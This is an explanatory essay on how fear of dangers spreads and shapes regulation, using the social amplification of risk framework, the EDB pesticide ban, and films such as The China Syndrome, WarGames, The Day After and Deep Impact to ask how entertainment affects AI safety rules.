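# How fear of AI spread through entertainment platforms affects safety regulation

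## How fear of a danger grows or fades as it spreads

The social amplification of risk is the process by which people, media and institutions strengthen or weaken signals about a danger, and so change the response to it. Researchers at Clark University and the research institute Decision Research set out the idea in 1988. They wanted to explain why some dangers that experts rate as minor lead to public uproar and new rules, while some they rate as serious lead to neither. Most of their examples were reactors, waste dumps and chemicals.

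Artificial intelligence now raises the same puzzle. Millions of people come across frightening claims about AI on entertainment platforms, the channels they use mainly for amusement, such as cinema, television, YouTube and TikTok. Does this make safety rules easier to pass, and if so, which harms do those rules address?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. Immediate AI harm is damage that AI systems already do, such as deepfakes, biased decisions, fraud or harm to children using chatbots. Someone who dreads the first may have no view on the second, and a law written for one may do nothing about the other. For both, legislators are limited by the room for regulation, which is the range of safety rules that politicians can pass and keep in force at a given time. The older research gives some reasons to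 doubt that more fear always makes more room.

### From signal to response

*The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) takes the word "amplification" from communications theory, where it covers both strengthening and weakening a signal. The process it describes begins with a "risk event". This can be an accident, but it can also be the discovery of a polluted well or a report that a chemical has turned up in food, even if nobody has died.

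Signals from the event pass through two stages. Information about the danger first travels between people and organisations, and society then responds to it. At both stages, the signals pass through amplification stations, which are people or organisations that receive a risk signal, alter it and pass it on. Kasperson and colleagues listed the scientist who makes and communicates the technical assessment, the institution that manages the risk, the news media, activist organisations, opinion leaders, personal networks and public agencies. Scientists are on this list, so a risk signal can change before any journalist receives it. Each member of the audience is also a station. A 2022 review by Kasperson, Webler and colleagues, *The social amplification of risk framework*, added social media platforms and influencers. Neither list mentions feature films or television drama, so evidence is needed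 to show whether a story about a murderous machine affects people as a news report does.

The 1988 paper proposed seven steps inside a station, which are easiest to follow when the station is a single person. Suppose a mother hears on the radio that a muffin mix contains traces of a pesticide. She has ignored most of the day's news, but she notices this item (filtering). She works out what the announcer meant (decoding) and guesses from a rule of thumb that other mixes probably contain the pesticide too (processing). She decides that children should not bear a cancer risk for the convenience of grain merchants (a value judgement). She talks it over with friends, forms an intention, and then acts on it by throwing out the box or calling her state representative. A warning can stop at any of these steps, and only a person who reaches the last one puts pressure on a politician.

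Four properties of information affect how far it spreads: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what its symbols call to mind. A large volume of reports can raise concern whether or not they are accurate. It also draws attention to one danger and away from others, hence the worry about crowding out, in which one danger takes attention, money or legislative time from another. When experts disagree openly, the public tends to become less sure that anyone understands the hazard, and people who already fear it probably fear it more. As examples of drama and symbols, Kasperson and colleagues gave the headline "Thousands Dead!" after the Chernobyl reactor accident and the mushroom cloud that many people picture when they hear "nuclear". They suspected that adding or deleting symbols might be the most powerful single way to change a message. If they were right, entertainment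 deserves more attention than they gave it in their list of stations, because it mostly supplies drama and symbols.

Some of this has experimental support. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the retelling amplified the risk. According to the 2022 review by Kasperson and colleagues, the messages in that experiment grew shorter and less accurate over a chain of ten people. This is good evidence for the first stage on a small scale, but it doesn't show what happens when the chain includes newspapers and regulators.

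In the second stage, much depends on whether an event seems to be a sign of future harm, which is its "signal value" in the 1988 paper's terms. A train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a reactor or genetic-engineering laboratory can cause far more if people take it to mean that nobody is in control and worse is coming. Group loyalty also matters. Once a danger becomes an issue between political camps, each side recruits, the rhetoric hardens, and members judge later evidence by their side's existing position. Stigma also plays a part, as people come to avoid a place or technology because of the images they associate with it.

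The public response to an accident has effects of its own, called secondary impacts. The 1988 list includes lost sales, falling property values, higher insurance costs, protest, damage to public trust and, most relevant here, changes in how the risk is monitored and regulated. Secondary impacts can spread to parties who had nothing to do with the event. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, rival French producers at first celebrated, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than a quarter, whoever made it. The paper's most consequential example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation but brought stricter rules for the whole nuclear industry.

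### The pesticide in the muffin mix

The muffin mix was a real case involving ethylene dibromide (EDB), a chemical that American farmers and millers used to kill pests in soil, fruit and stored grain. Refiners also added it to leaded petrol to clear lead deposits from engines. Kasperson and colleagues used the case to show how early information about a risk can be filtered. They say intense public concern about contaminated food and groundwater led the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to focus on those two routes of exposure, although the agency knew that petrol emissions were also a significant source. As a result, politicians, reporters and the public heard from the start about cancer from contaminated food and water, but not about exposure through the air.

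*Ethylene Dibromide* (Simpson, 1984), a briefing for the US Congress, describes how regulators came to restrict ethylene dibromide (EDB). By 1973 several studies had found that EDB caused cancers and mutations in test animals. The EPA opened a formal review in 1977 and proposed in December 1980 to cancel many uses, including grain fumigation. Little happened until inspectors found EDB in groundwater, first in Georgia in March 1982 and later in Florida, California and Hawaii. In September 1983 the EPA immediately suspended its use in soil and ordered an end to other agricultural uses. Florida began testing food that month, and by 20 December it had banned the sale of grain products with more than one part per billion, the smallest amount its tests could detect. Shops cleared these products from their shelves. On 3 February 1984 the EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, announced an emergency suspension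 for grain and recommended limits for food, including 30 parts per billion for ready-to-eat food. Massachusetts set its own limit at one part per billion.

The alarm came a decade after the animal evidence. The main changes in between were where people found the chemical and who found it. Powell (1996), in *The 1983-84 Suspensions of EDB Under FIFRA and the 1989 Asbestos Ban*, argues that data from outside the EPA set off the public alarm and that the agency could not calm it. A senior official had earlier manipulated scientific data to spare industry from regulation, which left the EPA with no credibility as a judge of the risk.

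About 230 million pounds of EDB a year went into petrol and about 20 million into pesticides, but tonnage is a poor guide to whether the alarm focused on the more dangerous source. *Pulling EDB-contaminated foods off supermarket shelves* (Greenberg, 2011) offers a better comparison. Greenberg, a chemist, sat on the panel that advised New Jersey on which foods to remove. The panel estimated the extra lifetime cancer risk from food at several possible limits on EDB and compared it with the risk from breathing ordinary air, which contained EDB from petrol.

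| Limit for ready-to-eat food | Extra cancer risk per million people, from food | Extra cancer risk per million people, from air |
|---|---|---|
| 30 parts per billion (EPA) | 190 | 80 |
| 5 parts per billion | 33 | 80 |
| 1 part per billion (Massachusetts) | 6 | 80 |

If all of a person's food contained EDB at the EPA's limit, the food was more dangerous than the air. At the lower Massachusetts limit, the air was about thirteen times as dangerous as the food. Much of what people ate was already near the Massachusetts limit. Commercial bread averaged 0.88 parts per billion across 23 samples, although the pulp of one batch of Mexican oranges contained more than 2,000. These risk estimates are all rough. Greenberg notes that extrapolating from huge doses in animals to tiny ones in people can introduce an error of a factor of ten thousand or more, and that in 1984 little was known about whether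 EDB was more harmful swallowed or inhaled.

The figures lend some support to the 1988 account, but Simpson complicates it. The EPA said that exposure from petrol was insignificant compared with exposure from farming, whereas New York State included the air in its own assessment and found a significantly higher total risk. It is hard to say that the agency simply ignored a danger it had measured, because its experts and New York's disagreed about how large the danger was.

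A third group at risk, workers who used EDB to fumigate milling machinery, barely figured in the public argument. The EPA put their added lifetime risk of cancer at one in ten, according to *An Analysis of EPA Pesticide Regulation* in the magazine *Resources*. That is several hundred times the highest figure in the table. Rats developed tumours when they breathed air with 10 parts per million of EDB, yet in May 1984 the legal limit in American workplaces was still 20. The workplace regulator had proposed a far lower limit but had not yet adopted it. The food scare helped these workers indirectly by ending many of the jobs that exposed them, but the emergency rules addressed EDB in food, which was what people feared. Meanwhile, American drivers kept using leaded petrol until the mid-1990s.

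The rules also had a drawback that shoppers could not see. Mills needed something else to kill insects, and the approved substitutes for EDB had similar health effects. Methyl bromide, the first replacement, turned out to damage the ozone layer.

### Dangers that cause little alarm

The fumigators are an example of attenuation, in which risk signals weaken and a danger gets less concern than expert assessment would suggest. Kasperson and colleagues gave better-known examples: smoking, driving without a seat belt, and indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses. Experts had documented all three thoroughly by 1988, but the public took relatively little interest. None of them produces a striking event on a particular day. Smokers and drivers also feel that they know the risk and have chosen it, and there is no company to blame for radon.

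Some attenuation is necessary, because nobody could get through a day while giving every hazard the attention it deserves, but it can also be deadly. In the 2022 review, Kasperson and colleagues discuss a study of opioid addiction in the United States by Cantor and colleagues. The study found that the public response stayed muted before 2011 even as the warning signals grew stronger, which allowed the problem to become a national emergency.

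The public could react to catastrophic AI risk with panic or with indifference. The risk is new, poorly understood and possibly beyond control, features that give an event high signal value. It is also remote from daily experience and hard to define. The same review reports work by Schweizer and colleagues on systemic risks, which are dangers that spread through connected systems. They name psychological distance, ambiguity and distrust of the scientific assessments as reasons why the public tends to underrate these risks.

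### How well the idea has stood up

Critics object first to this flexibility. Renn, Burns and colleagues (1992), some of whom had helped devise the framework, made the most ambitious early attempt to quantify it in *The social amplification of risk*. They compared 128 hazard events in the United States. For each, they recorded the physical damage and the volume of press coverage, asked lay people how they saw the risk, and had experts rate the wider social and economic impact. Coverage rose roughly in line with physical damage, which counts against the idea that the press covers hazards without regard to how serious they are. Public perception and groups' readiness to mobilise followed the number of people exposed more closely than the number killed or injured. Concern was also higher where people thought that those managing the risk had been incompetent.

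These are correlations across past events, so they cannot show whether heavy coverage alarmed the public or editors responded to existing alarm. The result about exposure may still apply to AI, since nearly everyone is exposed to it and it has so far killed few people.

A project for the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE, 2001) tried to derive testable hypotheses about what triggers amplification. It concluded that the framework could not capture the complexity of British risk controversies and would need new concepts before it had predictive power. The framework's defenders largely concede this. The 2022 review calls it a conceptual framework, not a theory, and considers it useful for organising evidence and suggesting hypotheses. That is a fair reply, but if the framework can accommodate alarm and indifference equally well, we learn very little from finding that a case fits it. Its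 narrower claims, such as that blame raises concern, are more useful because evidence could refute them.

The second, more fundamental complaint is that calling a risk "amplified" seems to imply that it has a true size, which experts know and the public has inflated. Two social scientists, Steve Rayner and Arie Rip, raised this objection in the year the framework appeared. The James Hutton Institute's *It was like the Titanic*, a 2019 commentary, asks how a researcher counting mentions of the Zika virus on Twitter would know how many are too many. Without a benchmark, "amplified" means only that the speaker thinks other people are talking about the risk too much, and the label can be used to dismiss them.

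Kasperson and colleagues had an answer in the original paper. They wrote that there is no such thing as "true" risk on one side and "distorted" risk on the other, because social processes help to determine what the risk is. Costs such as lost trust are real costs, and a technical assessment that counts only deaths and injuries leaves them out. On this view amplification may correct the experts. I do not think — 

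a sceptical reader might answer — that this settles the matter. The same paper opens by asking why risks that experts assess as minor cause such strong concern, and that question needs the expert assessment as its yardstick.

In *Managing the social amplification of risk*, Busby and Onggo (2012) instead treat amplification as something that groups accuse each other of. In interviews and focus groups about animal diseases such as bird flu, farmers, officials, scientists, parents and others each held to their own view of the risk and found reasons why everyone else was exaggerating it or playing it down. Some participants thought the media sensationalised bird flu, while virologists thought the media understated it out of ignorance. Busby and Onggo had expected lay people to use expert statements to correct their first impressions, but found no evidence that they did. When they built these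 habits into a computer simulation, the two simulated groups' views of the risk diverged much more than in a version without the habits. Some anxiety and economic loss also remained after the simulated outbreak had ended.

This is probably the safer way to use the word when discussing AI, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and experts disagree widely about the danger. Researchers can still trace how a warning grows stronger or weaker between a scientist's paper and a voter's opinion without judging whether the voter ends up too frightened.

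### From alarm to law

The framework is weakest at explaining how fear leads to regulation. The 1988 paper lists regulation among several secondary impacts but explains little about how it comes about. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* (Clahsen, van Kamp and colleagues, 2018) treats social amplification as only one of eight possible explanations, alongside others such as national culture and the role of expert advisers. In its example of pesticides in drinking water, the United States sets a separate limit for each chemical after weighing toxicity, costs and benefits, while the European Union applies one very low limit to almost all of them. Differences like this owe a good deal to legal tradition, regardless of what the public fears at the time.

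The EDB case shows how much existing law can matter. When the EPA announced its ban, it explained that the pesticide statute already allowed its head to halt the use of a product that posed an imminent hazard, before any formal hearing. Ruckelshaus needed no vote in Congress, so a few months of alarm were enough. Where no such statute exists, the alarm has to last through drafting, lobbying and a vote, and worry alone may not last that long. The issue also needs salience, which is how much it matters to people compared with other issues, not how worried they say they are. For example, a voter can tell a pollster that AI terrifies her but still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

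## 1979 to 1998: films, television and the rules that followed

Between 1979 and 1998, several frightening films and television dramas reached American audiences around the time the US government was acting on the dangers they depicted. Four cases are often cited as proof that entertainment can change policy: a thriller about a nuclear reactor, a film about a teenage hacker, a television drama about nuclear war, and a pair of films about objects from space. Experts had warned of all four dangers years earlier. It is harder to establish how much the films and the drama contributed, because other events were pushing governments to act at the same time.

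### *The China Syndrome* and Three Mile Island

*The China Syndrome* opened in more than 600 American cinemas on 16 March 1979. Jane Fonda plays a television reporter who witnesses a near-accident at a Californian nuclear plant and helps an engineer there expose shoddy construction. The title comes from a joke among nuclear experts about a reactor core so hot that it melts through the floor of the plant and keeps going towards China. A physicist in the film warns that such an accident could make "an area the size of Pennsylvania" uninhabitable.

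Twelve days later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and much of the core melted. Most of the radiation stayed inside the building. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, puts the average extra dose for the 2 million people in the area at about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

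Scientists had been arguing in public about meltdowns for most of the decade. *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), an NRC-sponsored history, describes how the Union of Concerned Scientists, a small group formed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged the government over emergency cooling systems in 1971. The group thought the press paid too little attention, so in 1972 it recruited the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who took the warning to about 3 million viewers of a television talk show. By one estimate, print coverage of nuclear power grew by 400 per cent between 1972 and 1976.

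The warnings that might have prevented the accident got no such publicity. In 1977 a very similar sequence of events began at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, but an operator stopped the leak in time. That year the engineer Carlyle Michelson drafted a report on how a gauge could mislead operators about the amount of water in the core. The NRC and the reactor's manufacturer received drafts, but neither followed them up.

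According to Krämer, in *The Politics of Independence*, the documentary maker Mike Gray began the film in 1973 or 1974 and researched it among nuclear scientists and engineers. The studio later merged it with a film Fonda was planning about Karen Silkwood, a plutonium plant worker who died in a car crash on her way to meet a reporter. Gray and Fonda therefore acted as amplification stations for a dispute already under way. They added a plot, a star and a memorable phrase, and when the accident happened, reporters used all three to explain what was going on inside the reactor. On the third day, the *New York Post* declared that Fonda was "at last shaping national policy".

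Opinion polls give that claim little support. Walker and Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* compare polls from October 1978 or earlier with polls from April 1979. The film and the accident both came between those polls, so nobody can measure their effects separately. The comparisons do limit how large the combined effect could have been. In the Harris poll, supporters of building more nuclear plants led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by one point shortly afterwards. The lead recovered to 19 points by August and was 12 in January 1980.

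On some questions opinion hardly moved. The share of Americans who called nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only two points between October and April. Harris found 56 per cent opposed to a plant in their own community five months before the film opened, and a CBS News–*New York Times* poll found the same figure after the accident. In that poll, approval for new plants was 46 per cent, down from 69 per cent in July 1977, but part of that fall came before the film. The film and the meltdown, which happened within a fortnight of each other, together changed views of safety so little that the film alone can't have changed them much.

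The new rules are better evidence than the polls because their content shows where they came from. Fonda described the film as an attack on greed, and its villain is a company that covers up bad construction. President Carter's commission of inquiry into the real accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, instead emphasised human failures, judging the equipment good enough that the accident would otherwise have been a minor incident. The NRC accordingly set stricter licensing requirements for senior operators, expanded the use of simulators in training and placed its own inspectors at every working plant. From August 1980 it would not approve a new operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan. The industry also set up an institute to inspect and rate plants. These measures did little to address the kind of construction fraud shown in the film.

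The NRC could do most of this with its existing powers, as the Environmental Protection Agency did when it banned the pesticide EDB five years later. Congress was more hesitant. In July 1979 the Senate three times narrowly rejected a proposal to let the NRC write emergency plans for states that refused to cooperate. Carter's advisers worried that a rival for the Democratic nomination would exploit anti-nuclear feeling, but they also saw petrol prices rising. Public anxiety about fuel limited what anti-nuclear feeling could achieve, and Carter told the country it did not have "the luxury of abandoning nuclear power".

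The film also has a reputation for having destroyed the industry. Stephen Dubner and Steven Levitt, who wrote *Freakonomics*, have argued that the fears it created kept Americans from building new reactors, a claim The American Prospect treated with some mockery. Annual figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* show when the collapse began:

| Years | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
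|---|---|---|
| 1971–1974 | 129 | 16 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 |
| 1979–1982 | 0 | 48 |

Orders for new American reactors fell from 42 in 1973 to four in 1975. The oil crisis had raised fuel prices and inflation, borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had forecast. These conditions hurt reactor projects more than coal plants because reactors cost more to build. In *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, Koomey calculates that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

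The accident still hurt the industry. The new rules added to the cost of plants under construction. Orders for new plants had already slumped, and the accident probably helped to stop them altogether. Utilities placed none for the rest of the century, and one industry leader joked that an executive who ordered a reactor would have to be "certified or committed". Yet builders finished many of the plants already on order, and the number of working reactors rose from 69 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. The film mainly helped people picture the accident, and it may have drawn larger crowds to the rallies that followed. Fonda and her husband, the activist Tom Hayden, toured 52 cities that autumn to argue for public control of large corporations, with nuclear power as their main example.

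### *WarGames* and the law on hacking

President Reagan watched *WarGames* on its opening weekend. In the film, a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a military computer that controls America's nuclear missiles. He starts what he thinks is a game, and the computer, which cannot tell a simulation from a war, nearly launches the missiles.

Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983. Kaplan (2016), a journalist who has written a history of cyber war, described in the *New York Times* what followed. At a White House meeting a few days later, Reagan retold the plot to his national security advisers and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". The question led to memos and studies among government departments. Fifteen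 months later Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government computers and communications.

This is the clearest path from a film to a government decision in any of the four cases, though it rests heavily on one reporter's reconstruction. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* and /Film's *Why Ronald Reagan Was Terrified Of A Beloved '80s Movie* both take the story from Kaplan. Officials with other motives also had fifteen months of meetings in which to shape the result. Still, the directive is real, and the account is specific about who asked what and when.

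Specialists learned nothing new from the film. Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the military, had been worrying about the security of networked computers for more than a decade. He had also helped with the script, according to *Let's play Global Thermonuclear War* (2016), a post on the forum MetaFilter. The warning thus passed from an engineer to two screenwriters, then to a president, and then to a general, who had to ask the specialists. *AMMC #2*, a film-club newsletter, says that Lawrence Lasker, one of the writers, arranged the screening and that his parents were friends of Reagan's. If so, a family friendship at last brought the expert warning to someone with the authority to demand an answer, and the public's reaction had little to do with it. Forty years later an aide to President Biden told a similar story about a *Mission: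 Impossible* film.

Congress separately focused on people who break into computers. BGR's *Ronald Reagan's Landmark Cybersecurity Policies Were Influenced By A Classic '80s Techno-Thriller* recounts that members watched clips from the film at hearings on computer security. By then they also had a real case, because in the summer of 1983 the FBI had caught the 414s, a group of young men and teenagers from Milwaukee named after their area code. The group had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and another at a New York cancer hospital. One member, aged 17, testified before a House subcommittee that September. No federal law dealt specifically with breaking into a computer, and two of the group eventually pleaded guilty to making harassing telephone calls.

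In October 1984, Congress made it a federal crime to enter a computer without permission to obtain classified information or financial records, or to interfere with a government machine. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 extended this to fraud, deliberate damage and trade in stolen passwords. BGR describes Reagan's directive as evolving into the 1986 Act, but the directive concerned how the government protected its own systems, while the Act concerned how courts punished people who broke in. Computer crime bills also predated the film. Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced one in 1977, and Florida passed its own law in 1978.

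The timing suggests that the story of a teenage intruder may have steered politicians towards punishing hackers and away from securing systems. Congress passed two laws against intruders before it passed one on protecting computers, and neither of the first two required anyone to choose better passwords. A new crime is also easy to create, since no company has to redesign a product and no agency needs a large budget on the day the law passes.

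NSDD-145, the measure most closely linked to the film, was about protecting computer systems. It gave the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the military. The directive covered sensitive but unclassified information as well as military secrets, and members of Congress objected to an intelligence agency supervising civilian databases. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave responsibility for unclassified federal systems to the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, and limited the NSA to advising. It also required federal agencies to write security plans and train their staff, but it imposed nothing on private firms.

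The arrests probably explain the criminal laws better than the film does, because they confronted prosecutors with an offence they could not properly charge. *WarGames* made that offence easy to picture and to explain to a committee. It may have drawn less attention to the other danger in its plot, which arises because the military has handed the decision to launch to a machine that misunderstands its task. That danger is much closer to catastrophic AI risk than teenage hacking is, and none of these measures dealt with it.

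### *The Day After* and the president's diary

On 20 November 1983 the television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack and its effects on people in Kansas. Estimates of the audience range from 80 million to more than 100 million. People already knew that nuclear war would be terrible. Scientists had said so since the 1940s, a large movement was calling for a freeze on nuclear weapons, and that same autumn researchers were warning of a "nuclear winter" in which smoke from burning cities would block out the sun. *War of the Worlds Revisited*, a study of viewers' moods by Daniel, Wolff and Smith, reports that *The Day After* differed from earlier films in how vividly it showed the effects of a blast at ground level.

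ABC announced the date of *The Day After* well in advance, so researchers could question people before it aired, which is rare in research on films. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone before and after the film on the same evening. Many people had predicted that it would significantly shift attitudes to the arms race, but the words "unexpected results" in the study's subtitle imply that they were wrong.

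Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, questioned members of households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. They focused on the salience of nuclear war and on whether people believed their own political actions could help to prevent one, rather than on policy. They argue that press reports of the opinion polls gave the wrong impression of the film's impact. The two studies need not conflict, because a viewer might keep her opinion of the defence budget but think about nuclear war more often, a change that polls on policy would miss.

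A survey taken on the night measures the shock but cannot show whether it lasts. A longer study measures more, but newspapers, schools and churches discussed the film for weeks, so even people who never watched it had been exposed to the argument. The longer trend also counts against a large effect. A University of Chicago master's thesis by Powell (not the historian of the EDB ban) reports that Americans' expectation of nuclear war had peaked in 1982. It was already falling when the film appeared, and war seemed no more imminent afterwards. Perhaps the public was already about as frightened as it was going to be. A drama about a familiar danger adds less fear than one about a danger most people have never considered.

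Officials expected the film to have a greater effect. In a memo held by the Reagan Library (2022), a supporter of the administration's defence policy who had already seen the film asks for permission to send an article to the *Wall Street Journal* before the broadcast. Conservatives were attacking the film's technical quality and ABC's decision to show it just before new American missiles reached Europe, and he worried that these complaints would look like quibbling beside such a powerful film. He wanted his article to steer conservatives towards a better argument. Some of what the public heard about the film therefore came from people who were trying to manage the alarm before it began.

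Reagan saw the film before the public did. In his diary, which Mental Floss quotes, he wrote that it was "very effective and left me greatly depressed". Popular accounts often go straight from this entry to the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Lowry writes in *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together* that the film "almost surely" helped hasten the end of the Cold War.

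The rest of the same diary entry supports this theory less than its most famous phrase does. Reagan concluded that America must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war, which he had already been saying. The first of the new missiles arrived in West Germany within days of the broadcast. Reagan had also proposed abolishing this class of weapon in November 1981, two years before he saw the film. A real alarm may have mattered as well. A NATO exercise in November 1983 worried the Soviet leadership, and reports of this later reached Reagan. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in Moscow in 1985 and proved willing to negotiate. The film may have strengthened a horror of nuclear war that Reagan already felt. It had by far the largest single-night audience of the films discussed here, but no regulation or treaty can be confidently traced to it.

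### Asteroids before and after Hollywood

*Deep Impact*, about a comet on course for Earth, opened on 8 May 1998. A House subcommittee held a hearing on the threat from asteroids on 21 May, and *Armageddon*, about an asteroid, opened on 1 July. That year NASA set a goal of finding, within ten years, 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across, which are large enough to threaten civilisation. These dates alone suggest that the films frightened Congress into acting on the threat.

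Scientists and Congress were already paying attention to the threat of asteroid and comet impacts before *Deep Impact* reached cinemas. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues proposed that a huge impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. Congress asked NASA to study the danger in 1990, and two years later a group of scientists delivered the Spaceguard Survey, a plan for a network of telescopes to find the large objects. In July 1994 astronomers around the world watched fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 strike Jupiter and leave dark scars as wide as the Earth. The House science committee then asked NASA how it could catalogue most of the large objects within a decade. In March 1998 astronomers announced that an asteroid called 1997 XF11 might come dangerously close in 2028, but withdrew the warning a day later.

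The name "Spaceguard" came from fiction. In Arthur C. Clarke's 1973 novel *Rendezvous with Rama*, an asteroid strike on Italy leads humanity to set up a system of that name to detect the next one. The scientists of 1992 borrowed the name for their proposal but developed its content themselves.

At the hearing in May, the subcommittee's chairman criticised NASA for spending less on the search for near-Earth asteroids than advisers had suggested. In *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, testimony less alarming than the films, the astronomer Clark Chapman (1998) told members that everyone should think about the danger but could "still sleep well at night". The subcommittee asked for an action plan, which it received on 9 June. *Armageddon* had not yet opened, so it cannot have prompted the plan. *Deep Impact* and the publicity for both films may have helped to fill the hearing room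 or bring the date forward, but the search target came from scientists' work years earlier.

The films' influence should be clearest in the years after their release, when nearly everyone in American politics had heard of them. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of a much more numerous group, objects at least 140 metres across, by the end of 2020. The National Academies' *Interim Report on Near-Earth Object Surveys and Hazard Mitigation Strategies* found that neither Congress nor the administration had sought new money for this, so NASA had to take funds from other programmes. NASA passed the target set in 1998 in 2011, three years late. It had found only about 40 per cent of the smaller objects by the 2020 deadline, mostly for lack of money, according to Ben-Itzhak's *NASA is crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid to test a plan*. The search was still unfinished in May 2025,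 and the House Science Committee's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025) lists NASA's progress on it among the subjects of a new hearing.

Politicians remembered the films. At a later hearing, reported by TerraDaily, Representative Anthony Weiner argued that a country able to spend $100 million on a summer film could afford to give NASA the means to deal with a real asteroid. The agency's head of space science replied that extending the search to smaller objects was premature. In 2007 another official told Congress that NASA could do no more with its "constrained resources" (AFP, *NASA pressed to avert catastrophic Deep Impact*, 2007). Films had made the asteroid threat well known but not a pressing concern, so legislators could set an ambitious target without funding it.

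### What a film can add to a catastrophic risk

These four cases probably exaggerate the power of films in general, because people remember them for what happened afterwards, while nobody keeps a list of the many frightening films that left the law unchanged. Even among these four, audience size is a poor guide to influence. The strongest evidence of influence concerns a private screening for one man, while *The Day After*, which had the biggest audience, had the least effect on policy.

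That man could order his own staff to look into the problem, and people who understood it were already available to answer him. At Three Mile Island, a regulator with broad powers had a damaged reactor to investigate. A technical plan for the asteroid search already existed. In each case a film could make a catastrophe easier to imagine, but officials acted on the parts they knew how to handle, by training operators, protecting computers and pointing telescopes at the sky. A film would be much less likely to lead to official action if no agency had authority over the danger it showed and experts had no agreed remedy, however many people it frightened.

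## 1989 to 2016: when public alarm produced rules and when it did not

Public alarm about a problem tends to rise quickly and then fade. The economist Anthony Downs called this pattern the issue-attention cycle in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) and divided it into five stages.

At first only experts and interest groups worry, although conditions are often at their worst. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that the government can soon solve the problem. In the third stage they learn how much money a solution would take and what those who benefit from the way things are would have to give up. Interest then declines as some people grow discouraged, others get bored, and a newer issue arrives. In the last stage the problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually carry on. Downs's example was the Office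 of Economic Opportunity, created for President Johnson's "War on Poverty". It lasted only until 1975, but some of its programmes, such as Head Start for young children, outlived it.

Downs thought a problem was most likely to go through this cycle if it hurt a minority, came from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful group, and was no longer exciting to watch. His account implies that reformers should act before the third stage.

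The political scientist John Kingdon explained in 1984 why public alarm often fails to produce rules. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise his theory as three separate streams: problems that compete for attention, policies that specialists work on, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. A policy window is a short period in which someone can join the three. The chance passes if nobody takes it, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and "Windows" of Opportunity*. Alarm draws attention to a problem and may help with the politics, but somebody must already have a workable remedy. After Three Mile Island, regulators could turn to operator training and emergency plans.

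Stephen Breyer, an American judge who joined the Supreme Court in 1994, was more worried about rules that did pass. Zubler's 1994 review of his book *Breaking the Vicious Circle* describes his complaint that publicity determines, almost by accident, which risks regulators take up. Breyer cited a 1990 study by advisers to the EPA, in which the public gave high priority to industrial pollution of waterways and low priority to radon, while experts ranked them the other way around. He also found that one aviation rule cost about $100,000 per life saved, while a hazardous waste rule cost $4.2 billion per life saved.

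The circle in Breyer's title begins with a public that misjudges risks. Congress responds with strict but inconsistent laws, scientific uncertainty makes regulators' decisions look arbitrary, and the public grows more suspicious and demands more action. Breyer wanted a small group of experienced civil servants, insulated from politics, to set priorities across agencies. Senator Joseph Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". Zubler accepted the economics but doubted that such officials would know where their authority should end. Breyer's figures show that spending was badly uneven, but they are weaker evidence that publicity caused this, since agencies also work under different statutes and some risks cost less to reduce than others.

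### How an alarm can outrun the evidence

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, tried to explain how a whole society can come to fear something on very little evidence. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples. Talk about a danger supplies examples, which makes the danger seem more plausible, which leads to more talk. Kuran and Sunstein named this process an availability cascade. People repeat a claim both because they assume that others know something they don't and because they want others to approve of them.

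The first motive can mislead even people who reason perfectly. Suppose the residents of a town are deciding whether a chemical in their water is dangerous, and they start with even odds. Each resident has one piece of private evidence, which is right 70 per cent of the time, and they announce their conclusions one after another. Evidence of danger multiplies the odds of danger by 7/3, and evidence of safety multiplies them by 3/7.

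| What a resident knows | Chance that the chemical is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One report of danger | 70% |
| Two independent reports of danger | 84% |
| Two reports of danger, plus private evidence of safety | 70% |
| Two reports of danger, plus private evidence of danger | 93% |

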